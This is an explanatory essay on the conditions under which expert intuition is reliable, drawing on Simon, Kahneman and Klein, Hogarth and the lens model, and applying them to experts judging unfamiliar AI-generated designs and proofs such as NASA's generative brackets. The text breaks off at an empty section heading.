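# When expert intuition is valid, and what it is worth in judging novel AI solutions

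## What expert intuition is and why its validity is in question

Expert intuition is a judgment that comes to an experienced person immediately, without awareness of what prompted it. A nurse feels that an infant is ill before the blood test comes back, a chess master sees a promising move, or an engineer glances at a drawing and thinks the design will break. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1940s and found that they can be remarkably accurate or badly wrong. An expert's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is right. The question of when to trust intuition has recently taken a new form, because experts now have to judge computer-generated solutions that resemble little they have seen before.

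At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the research engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial software to design brackets and mounts for spacecraft. He enters what the part has to hold and where it has to bolt on. The software then tests roughly one version a minute in simulation until it reaches a shape that is light and stiff. The resulting parts look like bones. On NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022), McClelland recalled that some people thought the parts were awesome, while others found them weird and scary-looking and "immediately see risk".

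Suppose one of those doubters has designed spaceflight brackets for twenty-five years. McClelland hands her a part, and she feels at once that it is wrong but can't say why. The engineer is invented, but the reaction is one he describes. Her feeling may be evidence about the part, because long experience has taught her something about how metal fails that she has never put into words. Or it may mostly be evidence about her own past, in which she saw thousands of brackets built up from flat plates and none that looked like this. McClelland reports that in the applications where he compared the two, the AI's designs had stresses three to ten times lower than the human ones, which would make her feeling mistaken in those cases. But he champions the method at Goddard, and he offers only an impression of his colleagues' reactions, with no count of how often they were right.

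### Intuition as recognition

The usual account of what happens in the engineer's head comes from Herbert Simon, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon imagined a gifted cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers, then adds that she has no systematic rules and relies on intuition and experience. Simon thought she had stated the theory very well. He wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", meaning that a cue in the situation prompts the expert to recall something stored in memory, which provides the answer.

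A cue is any feature of a case that the judge reacts to, knowingly or not. For the engineer, it could be the thickness of a strut, the tightness of an inside corner or the absence of flat faces, and she needn't be able to name it. Simon compared this to recognising a friend, which we do instantly without knowing which features we rely on. We couldn't describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. So the engineer's silence when McClelland asks for a reason tells him very little about her skill, because skilled judges often can't explain their judgments and neither can people who are guessing.

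Simon modelled expert memory as a large set of if-then rules, "a sort of indexed encyclopedia", in which a familiar pattern (the "if") triggers an action or a piece of knowledge (the "then"). Programmers could write and run such rules, and he took this as a reason to stop treating intuition as mysterious. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight.

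In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorsed Simon's definition of intuition, although they came from schools of psychology with nearly opposite views of experts. The definition is appealing partly because it treats intuition as an ordinary process, which can go well or badly for ordinary reasons. An answer drawn from memory can only be as good as the experience stored there. If the engineer has seen slender struts crack on the test stand, her alarm may reflect that experience. If she has only seen plates and ribs, it may reflect nothing more than the lack of a match. She can't tell which from the feeling alone.

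### Deliberate checking

Intuition differs from deliberate checking, in which the expert names a fault that other people can verify. "It looks wrong" is an intuition, whereas "the strut beside the left bolt is too thin for the launch load" is the result of a check, which any stress analyst can confirm or refute by calculation.

Checking an intuitive answer takes effort, and people often skip it even when the check is easy. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick gave to students. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but one addition shows that this is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. About half the students at places like MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less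 selective universities.

Engineers at Goddard have better tools for checking parts than mental arithmetic. According to create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, they use finite element modelling, which divides a part into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each, and vibration tests on the physical object. Holmes's *Text-to-spaceship* describes a newer version of the workflow, in which an engineer can discuss what she needs with an AI agent and get back a model of the part and a stress analysis report. She then has something to check from the start, though a careful reviewer would still want an analysis that the design system didn't produce.

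In practice, intuition and analysis work together. Simon pointed out that a chess master playing many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and almost wholly by recognition, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where there is time to analyse. McClelland wants people to keep looking at the software's output. He told NASA that "human intuition knows what looks right" and that the algorithm, left to itself, sometimes makes structures too thin. When an engineer spots a suspicious strut, her intuition has shown her where to look. Once the analysis confirms that the strut would fail, the case against it no longer depends on her twenty-five years of experience.

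The case is harder when an engineer still feels that a part is wrong but the analysis finds nothing. Either she is mistaken or the analysis left something out. McClelland said in 2022 that his design tools did not simulate heat, so she might be reacting to a thermal problem that a stress calculation would not reveal. A clean stress report should make everyone take her hunch less seriously, but it can't rule out problems that the analysis didn't simulate.

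### Two traditions of research on experts

Naturalistic decision-making, the tradition associated with Klein, studies experts at work. In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues investigated how commanders of firefighting companies make decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and adjusted or dropped it if it seemed likely to fail. Researchers in this tradition observe people in the field and interview them closely about particular incidents, because they don't expect experts to explain their decisions accurately if simply asked. They have also studied expert failures, but their research has generally left them admiring experts and wary of attempts to replace them with formulas.

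Researchers in the heuristics and biases tradition, associated with Kahneman and Amos Tversky, look for systematic errors in judgment. Their scepticism goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about twenty studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, despite using less information. Kahneman read Meehl while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could predict how each candidate would do, even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He and Tversky later found that even authors of statistics textbooks chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition. Researchers in this tradition mostly run controlled experiments or compare experts with a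 formula, and they expect the experts to do poorly.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the two sides measure expertise. Klein's colleagues usually call someone an expert if her peers do and her reputation is backed by objective success. Kahneman's colleagues prefer to compare her performance with that of the best available model. A clinician can do better than a novice and worse than a formula, so both sides can be right about the same person. The bracket engineer's colleagues may be right that she is the best engineer in the building, but her judgment of a strange part could still be worse than a simulation's.

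By 2009 Kahneman and Klein had agreed that trust in an expert's intuition should depend on the kind of task and on the expert's chance to learn it, not on how sure the expert feels. People don't know where their intuitions come from, and an intuition based on skill can feel the same as one that isn't.

### What one would need to know about the engineer

If her confidence doesn't settle the matter, her history might. Much of that history is feedback, or what a judge later learns about whether a judgment was right. She has presumably had a fair amount on ordinary brackets, since analysts sent some designs back and others failed in testing. The feedback would have come slowly, because by McClelland's account NASA teams often design for years before they build anything to test. It would also have come mainly from designs she approved, since when she turns a design down, usually nobody builds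 it and she never learns whether it would have held.

This makes false rejections particularly hard to notice. A false rejection is a judgment that a correct solution is wrong. A bracket is correct if it carries its loads, fits its interfaces and can be made in a real workshop. If the expert approves a bad part, it may crack on the test stand, and she will hear about it. But when she rejects a good one, the team makes a heavier part, the mission flies, and everyone can go on thinking she was right.

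She has had feedback on only some kinds of design. An expert's validated range is the set of cases on which someone has checked her judgments against outcomes and found them reliable. Brackets made of plates and ribs may well fall inside her range, but bone-like parts probably don't. She may still be right about these parts, but her good record with plates doesn't show that she is.

Experts can also leave their validated range without noticing. McClelland thinks that the engineers who know most about milling, including some who own a mill, tend to have the most misconceptions about what milling can now do. Older machines had handles that moved the cutter, while a modern computer-controlled mill can approach the metal from almost any direction. An engineer who says that nobody could machine a certain part may have been right about the machines she learned on. This is again one man's impression,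 but good experience could plausibly become outdated this way.

The base rate is the share of solutions of a given kind that are correct, before anyone has judged the one at hand. If 95 of every 100 parts from the software would pass all their tests, anyone looking at a new one should start out fairly confident in it, and the engineer's frown would have to be strong evidence to reverse that. If only 30 would pass, there was already reason to expect a bad part before she frowned. How much her frown should change anyone's confidence depends on how much more often she rejects bad parts than good ones, which is called the likelihood ratio. McClelland's team has found more than 60 applications for the method, but that figure doesn't provide a base rate because it counts uses and leaves out how many first attempts had to be fixed or thrown away.

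### Why this matters for AI

Developers use people's judgments both to train AI systems and to assess them. In training, they often ask people to rate or compare a system's answers, then adjust the system to produce more of what the raters preferred. In assessment, they ask experts to grade work that has no answer key. If the experts dislike a correct solution because it is strange, they may mark it wrong during both training and assessment. The system then learns to avoid solutions like it, and its test scores understate what it can do.

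A mistaken rejection does less harm with NASA's brackets. McClelland told *create* that his design software is not generative AI in the sense that large language models are. It works towards numerical targets such as low mass, so a colleague's dislike of one design doesn't alter the next, and a mistaken rejection loses the agency only one good bracket. When a system learns from experts' judgments, the same mistake can spread to every later answer of that kind.

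Some designs look wrong because they are wrong, as McClelland's too-thin structures do, so telling experts to ignore their hunches would be a poor remedy. The important question is how often experts reject good solutions compared with bad ones, and some kinds of evidence answer it better than others. Researchers who interview experts learn what cues they use but seldom how often they are right. Those who compare judgments with outcomes, or study records of people overriding algorithms, can count errors, though mostly on familiar kinds of work. Experiments can isolate the effect of feedback or unfamiliarity but are somewhat less realistic. Tests on AI-made work with known answers come closest to the engineer's situation. Single cases prove that experts can wrongly dismiss a correct solution, but not how often they do.

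## The two conditions Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Simon defined intuition as recognition, and Kahneman and Klein derived their two conditions from that definition. The environment must offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn what they mean. If either condition is not met, an intuition can still be right, but only by luck.

Kahneman and Klein credited earlier researchers with much of this account and did not present it as a discovery. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a consensus going back to the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman counted three conditions, presumably because he treated practice and feedback separately.

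### Valid cues

Environment validity is how reliably the available cues predict outcomes in a given kind of task. It doesn't depend on who is judging. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives some early sign of it, so fire commanders have cues to learn. In the stock market, by contrast, if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Even a trader with thirty years' experience of picking shares has therefore had almost no reliable cues to learn from.

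Kahneman and Klein require that someone could specify the cues in principle, even if the expert herself can't.

A valid environment can still be uncertain. Suppose a poker player takes only even-money bets that she has a 60% chance of winning. Over a hundred bets of $10, she can expect to finish about $200 ahead, even though she will lose around forty. Someone who watched only a few bets might think she is a bad player. Poker counts as highly valid because good play reliably improves the odds. Kahneman and Klein also describe warfare as highly valid but uncertain. It may well be regular enough, but few officers fight enough battles to learn from them.

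### Practice and feedback

The amount of practice people need varies widely. A common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, while a child can learn what a dog is from seeing a modest number of animals. Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers got the 10,000-hour figure by studying people who had succeeded, who were probably gifted to begin with, and that some grandmasters have needed only about 3,000 hours. They also warn that improvement levels off when the cases stop being challenging. A doctor who spends 10,000 hours on elementary cases becomes very good at those, but not necessarily at harder ones.

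Practice teaches little unless the person finds out how her judgments turned out. Kahneman and Klein want this feedback to be "both rapid and unequivocal", which makes sense if learning means connecting an outcome with the cues that came before it. If the outcome arrives two years later, the expert may have forgotten what she noticed, and other things could have caused the result. If the outcome is ambiguous, she can read it as confirming whatever she thought. A psychotherapist sees within the hour how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never learn how the patient is doing five years later. Her experience could make her good at predicting immediate reactions without improving her predictions of long-term outcomes.

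"Unequivocal" is probably too strict if it has to hold for every case. The poker player gets her result within minutes, but she can't tell from one lost hand whether the bet was a mistake. She can learn because she plays thousands of hands and the luck averages out. An engineer who sees two or three of her designs tested each year would need much clearer results to learn as much.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people learn slowly from outcomes alone, even when they see them immediately. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of research in which people predicted something from a set of cues. People improved in the learning studies, which averaged about a hundred practice trials, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the outcome after each judgment helped. Telling them how the cues related to the outcome did help.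 This suggests that experts learn a fair amount from teachers and textbooks, as well as from their own successes and mistakes. It hardly refutes Kahneman and Klein, though, because a hundred trials is very little practice compared with a career.

Even good conditions don't guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed and still gave too much weight to a player's looks.

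### How the conditions fail

In some tasks, nobody can learn because there are no usable cues. The standard example is long-term political forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task. They ask readers to suppose that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could say how. More practice wouldn't help forecasters and might even hurt, because some will be right several times running by chance and conclude that they are skilled.

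In other tasks, the cues exist but the expert hasn't encountered them. Kahneman and Klein's example is a crew facing a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Steel weakens predictably as it heats, so the environment is as regular as in any other fire, but the commanders have never had the chance to learn its cues.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The decision researcher Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked" for environments where this happens in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his best-known example. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid fever before the usual symptoms appeared. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues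 with his fingers and then announced who would fall ill. His predictions always came true, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

In the typhoid case, the feedback was fairly quick and could hardly have been clearer, but the outcome also has to be independent of the judgment. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, an essay written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein asks for feedback that is "accurate and timely", which covers this case better.

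Hogarth and colleagues generalise the idea by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which she uses what she has learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. They imagine a personnel manager who hires people on the strength of a test. There are several ways in which her experience can mislead her:

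- She hires only applicants who score above 10, so she never sees how the others would have done.
- The people she hires get excellent mentors. They do well partly for that reason, and she credits the test.
- The local university lowers its admission standards and the strongest candidates stop applying. She doesn't know this and goes on judging by the old applicants.

More experience won't necessarily correct any of these errors, because the next hundred hires will be selected the same way. The bracket engineer has the first problem, since nobody builds the parts she rejects. In the related "hot stove" effect, a manager abandons a new process after a bad start and so never finds out whether it would have improved.

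Wickedness comes in degrees and is different from difficulty. Hogarth and colleagues note that predictions can be worse in a kind environment with a lot of random noise than in some wicked ones. But a person in the noisy environment can discover from her own results that she is often wrong.

### Fractionated expertise

The conditions apply separately to each of the many tasks in most professions. An auditor may be very good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and they think it is the rule. An earlier review by James Shanteau sorted professions into those with and without real expertise, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups.

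The boundary is hard to see because the knowledge on either side of it looks much the same. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced, which depends on what everyone else already believes about the company. She would use the same reports and vocabulary for both questions, and her clients would probably not notice when she moved from one to the other.

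Kahneman and Klein had different experts in mind. Klein was thinking of people who do one job and occasionally meet a strange case, such as a physician who realises that a set of symptoms fits no familiar disease and starts a deliberate search. He regards noticing such a case as a mark of real expertise. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who apply knowledge that serves them well for one purpose to another without noticing the change. Both clearly happen, and it matters which is more common when an expert meets something new, but the 2009 article doesn't settle that.

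### Why confidence is a poor guide

An expert who has crossed such a boundary may feel just as confident as before. According to Kahneman and Klein, this is because confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and much less on how good it is.

They give the example of Julie, a university student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a number about as impressive as reading at four. But early reading is a weak predictor of university grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. People answer the easier question of how precocious Julie was, then convert that answer into a grade. If they also heard that she loved books at five, they would probably feel even surer because the two facts form a coherent story, although the second adds almost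 no evidence.

Kahneman and Klein add that experts can be good at noticing when something breaks a familiar pattern but bad at noticing where their own judgments come from.

Kahneman and Klein make a partial exception for some professions. Engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists usually resist giving opinions outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes. A structural engineer knows to ask colleagues who work with other materials about those materials. This counts somewhat in favour of the bracket engineer. However, a bone-like bracket uses familiar metal and carries familiar loads, so she may not see it as outside her field.

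### The lens model

An equation shows how these failures differ. It comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a judgment and the outcome it tries to predict both depend on the same cues. Imagine that the engineer rates the strength of a hundred brackets from their drawings and that a test lab then loads each one until it breaks. A researcher records cues such as strut thickness and corner radius. He fits one formula that predicts the breaking load from a weighted sum of the cues, and another that predicts the engineer's ratings from the same cues. The equation then breaks her accuracy into parts:

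r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is her accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the actual breaking loads. At 1 they agree perfectly, and at 0 her ratings are useless.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes. It puts a number on environment validity.
- Rs is her consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows her ratings. It falls if she rates the same drawing differently on Monday and Friday.
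- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights that they really have.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for instance, she is picking up something real that the researcher didn't record.

If C is zero, the second half of the equation disappears and accuracy is G times Re times Rs. A low value for any of the three then makes accuracy low, however high the others are. The table gives three examples, with C at zero and invented values for the rest.

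| Task | Re | G | Rs | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and familiar | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 0.77 |
| Irregular | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 0.26 |
| Regular, but the learned cue weights no longer fit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | about 0.16 |

The expert applies her policy equally consistently in all three cases, so a colleague who saw only her judgments could not tell the cases apart. In the irregular task, nobody using these cues could do much better than she does. When her cue weights no longer fit, a different set of weights would predict the outcomes very well, but she has learned the wrong ones for this kind of object. G can even fall below zero if features that used to signal weakness now go with strength, in which case her low ratings would be slight evidence that the object is good.

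Across 259 tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55, with average matching (G) of 0.81, consistency of 0.80 and predictability of 0.79. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.) A G of 0.2 is therefore far below average. It represents what could happen if the relation between cues and outcomes changed after the expert had learned it, but showing that this had happened in a real case would require separate evidence.

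Karelaia and Hogarth also confirm that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching the true weights, and no more accurate overall. Larrick and Feiler give the similar example of an astrologer, who can reason eloquently and consistently about the stars without predicting anything.

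Setting C to zero is a little unfair to experts. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which suggests that experts often use information that researchers fail to list. If the engineer had a C of 0.17, her accuracy would rise to about 0.80 in the familiar task and 0.33 in the irregular one, but to only 0.19 where her weights no longer fit.

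The irregular case may also be slightly too generous to the expert, because judges in field studies tended to be less consistent when the environment was less predictable (a correlation of 0.52). This relation vanished when Karelaia and Hogarth included the laboratory studies. An expert in an irregular field may therefore contradict herself now and then, which would at least warn her colleagues. They have no reason to expect such a warning when her cue weights are out of date, because she still judges the same way.

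### What they still disagreed about

The 2009 article is subtitled "A Failure to Disagree". Klein later called this somewhat misleading, "because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman said that after six or seven years of work they had agreed on the boundaries of good intuition but "did not really agree", because he was still critical of experts and Klein still admired them.

Part of their disagreement was a matter of taste. Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules produce stupid mistakes, and Kahneman enjoyed seeing smug experts proved wrong. But they also gave different practical advice in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly soon after the article appeared. Kahneman said he would be wary of expert intuition except about things the expert had dealt with many times, and that he trusted it less than Klein did when a problem was unique or nearly so. Klein thought most business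 decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for an experienced person's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman wanted people to postpone intuition until they had gathered the facts. Klein worried that techniques for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

They even disagreed about checklists. Klein liked them for repetitive work such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but thought less clear situations call for judgment about whether the items apply. Kahneman thought people need checklists most in unclear situations, because checklists restrain overconfidence.

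Klein, however, told the interviewers that people should never simply act on a gut feeling, but should treat it as important data and examine it deliberately. Kahneman said that people sometimes have to follow their intuition, when there is no time for anything else. They differ mainly on how much weight an intuition deserves when the conditions only partly hold, and the article gives no formula for that.

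### Gigerenzer's rules of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a critic of Kahneman's for decades, explains expert intuition differently. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell* (Gigerenzer, 2023), he argues that intuition is the unconscious use of simple rules that suit their environment. He had told a newspaper interviewer (Dreifus, 2007) that a gut feeling is fast, strong enough to act on and not a calculation.

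One such rule is the recognition heuristic. Someone who is asked which of two foreign cities is larger, and has heard of only one, picks that one. This is not what Simon meant by recognition, because she has no stored fact about either city's size. The rule works because people tend to hear more about large cities, so it would fail in a region where the famous towns were small resorts.

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, summarise how Gigerenzer departs from the heuristics and biases tradition. He judges a rule by how well it fits the environment where people use it rather than by whether it obeys logic or probability theory. A rule that ignores most of the information may do very well if it keeps the part that matters.

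The two accounts set similar conditions for trusting intuition. Gigerenzer's definition in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* also makes intuition depend on long experience, and he adds that learning from experience requires feedback. The difference between the accounts may matter more when the expert meets something unfamiliar. If her intuition comes from stored patterns, she may have no relevant ones to retrieve. A simple rule will still give her an answer, which may well be right if the rule rests on something that is also true of the new case. An engineer whose unspoken rule is "sharp inside corners crack" could apply it sensibly to a bone-like part, but she will misjudge that part if her rule is "sound parts have flat faces". She may not know which rule she is using, so one would still have to test her judgments.

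### Can anyone know validity in advance?

These conditions would be of little practical use if people could tell how valid an environment is only after its experts had succeeded or failed. Kahneman and Klein concede part of this problem. The result of Tetlock's study of political forecasts was not obvious when he began, and it took about fifteen years to become clear. The advice to trust experts in valid environments also becomes circular if people call an environment valid because its experts do well, since it then amounts to trusting experts who do well.

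Kahneman and Klein's definition avoids the circle because validity depends on the relation between cues and outcomes, not on how experts perform. A researcher can estimate Re without asking any expert for an opinion, by collecting old cases, listing the cues and seeing how well a formula predicts the results. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. The argument about share prices gives a reason to distrust stock-pickers before anyone has tested one, and physics gives a reason to expect warning signs before a floor collapses. People can also check an expert's opportunity to learn beforehand, by asking how many cases she has seen, how soon she heard the results, and what became of the cases she rejected.

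This answers the charge of circularity, but some of the practical difficulty remains. A formula can use only the cues somebody thought to list. Some of the signs neonatal nurses used to recognise infection were not yet in the medical literature, so a formula built from textbooks could have made the task look less predictable than it was. A more serious limit is that old cases show only how the cues worked in the past. The personnel manager could have had years of good data on her test before the applicants changed. A high Re on an old kind of object doesn't show that the same weights apply to a new kind, so somebody has to test a number of the new objects.

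## What a confident rejection of a novel AI solution is worth in theory

Until somebody has tested a good number of the new objects, people often have little besides the expert's reaction to go on. The case for making little of that reaction goes roughly like this:

1. An expert's intuition comes from matching the case in front of her to patterns in her memory.
2. She built up those patterns from solutions that people made.
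3. An AI's solution may match none of them, or it may match a pattern that goes with error only in human work.
4. So when an AI's solution feels wrong to her, the feeling doesn't show whether it is wrong or merely unfamiliar.

If this is right, the expert's judgment has not been validated on novel AI solutions, and her good record on ordinary work is a poor guide to whether her verdicts on them are correct. The argument is plausible, but each step is only partly true, and the conclusion is too strong.

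### Where the patterns come from

Experts can judge a design by imagining how it would behave, as well as by recognising familiar patterns. An engineer can picture the load passing from a bolt into a bracket's strut and the strut starting to bend, much as Klein's fire commanders tried out their plans in their heads. She needs to know about metal but doesn't need to remember a similar bracket, so this could work on a shape she has never seen. It takes longer than a glance, and she can usually describe what she pictured. The argument therefore applies mainly to her immediate feeling, and less to what she thinks a few minutes later.

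Not all her patterns come from human-made solutions, either. She has watched metal crack, and it cracks the same way whoever designed the part. Mathematicians are in a different position, because people wrote nearly every proof they learned from, including the flawed ones. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, describes a mathematical sense of smell that warns people when something doesn't add up. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he says that flawed AI proofs can look perfect. Their errors are subtle but turn out to be stupid once he spots them: "No human would have actually made that mistake." Mathematicians who learned to detect human mistakes may miss these. The argument should therefore be stronger for proofs and computer programs than for brackets, because engineers learn much of what they know from how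 materials behave.

### Cues that change their meaning

There is better evidence that a cue can indicate error in one kind of case but not in another. Kahneman and Klein mention that a few of the signs neonatal nurses use to recognise infection are the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse who had worked only with adults could therefore look at a sick newborn and feel reassured, even if her memory and eyesight were good.

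Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal in scientific writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) and used a detector to identify those probably written with AI help. They measured the complexity of the prose by sentence and word length, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that polished, complex prose used to take effort, so it tended to come from careful people, whereas now it takes almost none.

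This finding is a correlation that relies on an imperfect detector, and the data predate much better models. Publication also measures what reviewers thought of a paper, not whether it was right. If anything, the result reflects well on the reviewers, who evidently weren't swayed by the prose. But the study suggests that a cue can reverse its meaning when the maker of the work changes, which the lens model would treat as a case of cue weights that no longer fit.

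In this example, the outdated cue would lead a hasty reader to accept bad work. Tao has the same worry in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. Terrible writing used to give away terrible mathematicians, he says, but "AI has broken that signal." So an expert can be too hard on AI solutions that look strange and too easy on those that look normal.

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) offers a general theory of how experts go wrong outside their field. When a problem resembles the ones they trained on but has different causes, experts may apply their usual reasoning and feel no doubt, because everything seems familiar. Thinking harder doesn't help, because they keep thinking in the same terms. Mars expects the error to be worst when the two fields share a vocabulary, when people want an immediate answer and when feedback is slow. The main example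 is the physicists and mathematicians who built financial models before the 2008 crisis. Their equations looked much like those of physics, but traders, unlike particles, react to what others believe.

Mars presents this as theory, without new data, and the example isn't enough to support the claim that experts in this position reliably do worse than novices. People who knew no physics would certainly not have built those models, but that doesn't mean they would have judged the risks any better.

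The bone-like bracket is also nearly the reverse of Mars's case. It looks unfamiliar, but it carries loads through metal like any other bracket, so the engineer knows the causes involved. Mars contrasts the theory with older research on this situation, in which people fail to use what they know because a new problem doesn't look like the old one. A hint often helps them, so the engineer might judge the bracket well if a colleague asked her to trace the load through it. The physicist in the stock market has a worse problem, because he doesn't have the knowledge he needs. A mathematician who reads a well-written AI proof with an inhuman mistake in it is probably somewhere in between.

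### Noticing an anomaly and knowing that it is an error

When the engineer says she has never seen a part like this, she is reporting an anomaly and is almost certainly right. Her further claim that it won't hold rests on an intuition, and Kahneman and Klein noted that experts are better at spotting a broken pattern than at telling whether their own intuitions are sound.

In ordinary work, it is reasonable for an engineer to assume that an odd-looking part is wrong. Human designers mostly follow conventions, so an odd-looking part often means that somebody made a mistake. Suppose 40% of bad human-designed parts look odd and only 4% of good ones do. Oddness is then ten times as common among the bad parts, and an engineer who objects to it will do well. Now suppose she moves to parts from the design software, where 98% of the bad ones look odd and so do 95% of the good ones. She notices oddness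 as well as ever, but it is now almost equally common in both groups, so it barely helps her distinguish bad parts from good ones.

She won't feel the difference, so asking her whether she is sure is unlikely to help. Asking whether she has seen this sort of thing fail or has just never seen it might help a little, though she may not know that either. A better model is Klein's physician, who treats an unfamiliar set of symptoms as a reason to investigate. The engineer could treat a strange bracket the same way.

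This argument shows only that her feeling could be much less informative about AI solutions than about human ones. It could still be worth something, because bad parts might strike her as odd in a different way from good ones, even if she can't say how.

### What experts can still judge

Some constraints hold for every solution. No engine can give out more energy than it takes in, and mathematicians have proved that no method can trisect every angle with a ruler and compass. An expert with a feel for such limits can often tell at a glance that a solution breaks one, whether a person or an AI produced it.

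Impossibility results have conditions, and people forget them. For example, if a method sorts a list purely by comparing pairs of items, the minimum number of comparisons it needs grows somewhat faster than the length of the list. A programmer who forgets the condition might reject any sorting method that is faster than this. But the limit doesn't apply to radix sort, which sorts numbers digit by digit and never compares two of them. So experts should say which constraint they think a solution violates and let other people check whether it applies.

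People can also recognise good answers that they could never have found. Kahneman and Klein describe a test in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find "sky", but everyone sees that it fits. They also say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but that weaker players could appreciate their ideas once led through them. An expert who couldn't have designed the bracket might still see that it is good.

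Both examples depend on help that an AI solution may not provide. "Sky" works because everyone already has the associations, and the chess players had a guide. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao expects mathematicians to have to verify 100,000-line proofs that "no one understands", perhaps not even the people who wrote the prompts. It is a good sign when an answer suddenly makes sense to an expert, but a failure to make sense is weaker evidence against the answer, because the explanation may be poor or missing.

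Some solutions are more novel than others. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics*, published on the company's own site in March 2026, reports that Tao found the models of the time better at scanning known methods than at deep original ideas. That assessment may become outdated. But when a solution combines familiar parts in a new way, an expert can judge the parts using patterns she has learned, and only the way they fit together is unfamiliar to her.

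Tao also warns there that a polished argument can hide its weak step. He recommends formal verification with tools such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a precise formal language, without relying on recognition. Once Lean has accepted a proof, and people have confirmed that the formal statement is the one they care about, a mathematician's feeling that the proof is wrong is hardly any evidence against it. She may still dislike the proof because it explains nothing. Tao takes that complaint seriously, since he thinks other mathematicians have to understand a result and want to use it, but the complaint doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

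Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that experts can learn. The neonatal nurses learned signs in infants that contradict those in adults, and an engineer could learn what a bad bone-like bracket looks like. Someone would have to check her verdicts, including by building some of the parts she rejected, and tell her the results.

The person who records whether an expert's verdicts were right needn't be an expert. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can tell today whether that is true, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, a manager who can't read a stress drawing could write down the engineer's verdict, have the part loaded until it breaks and compare the verdict with the result. Such a record may not stay valid for long, though. If the next version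 of the software makes different shapes and different mistakes, the engineer will be in the same position as the personnel manager whose applicants changed without her knowledge.

### The view that experts are indispensable

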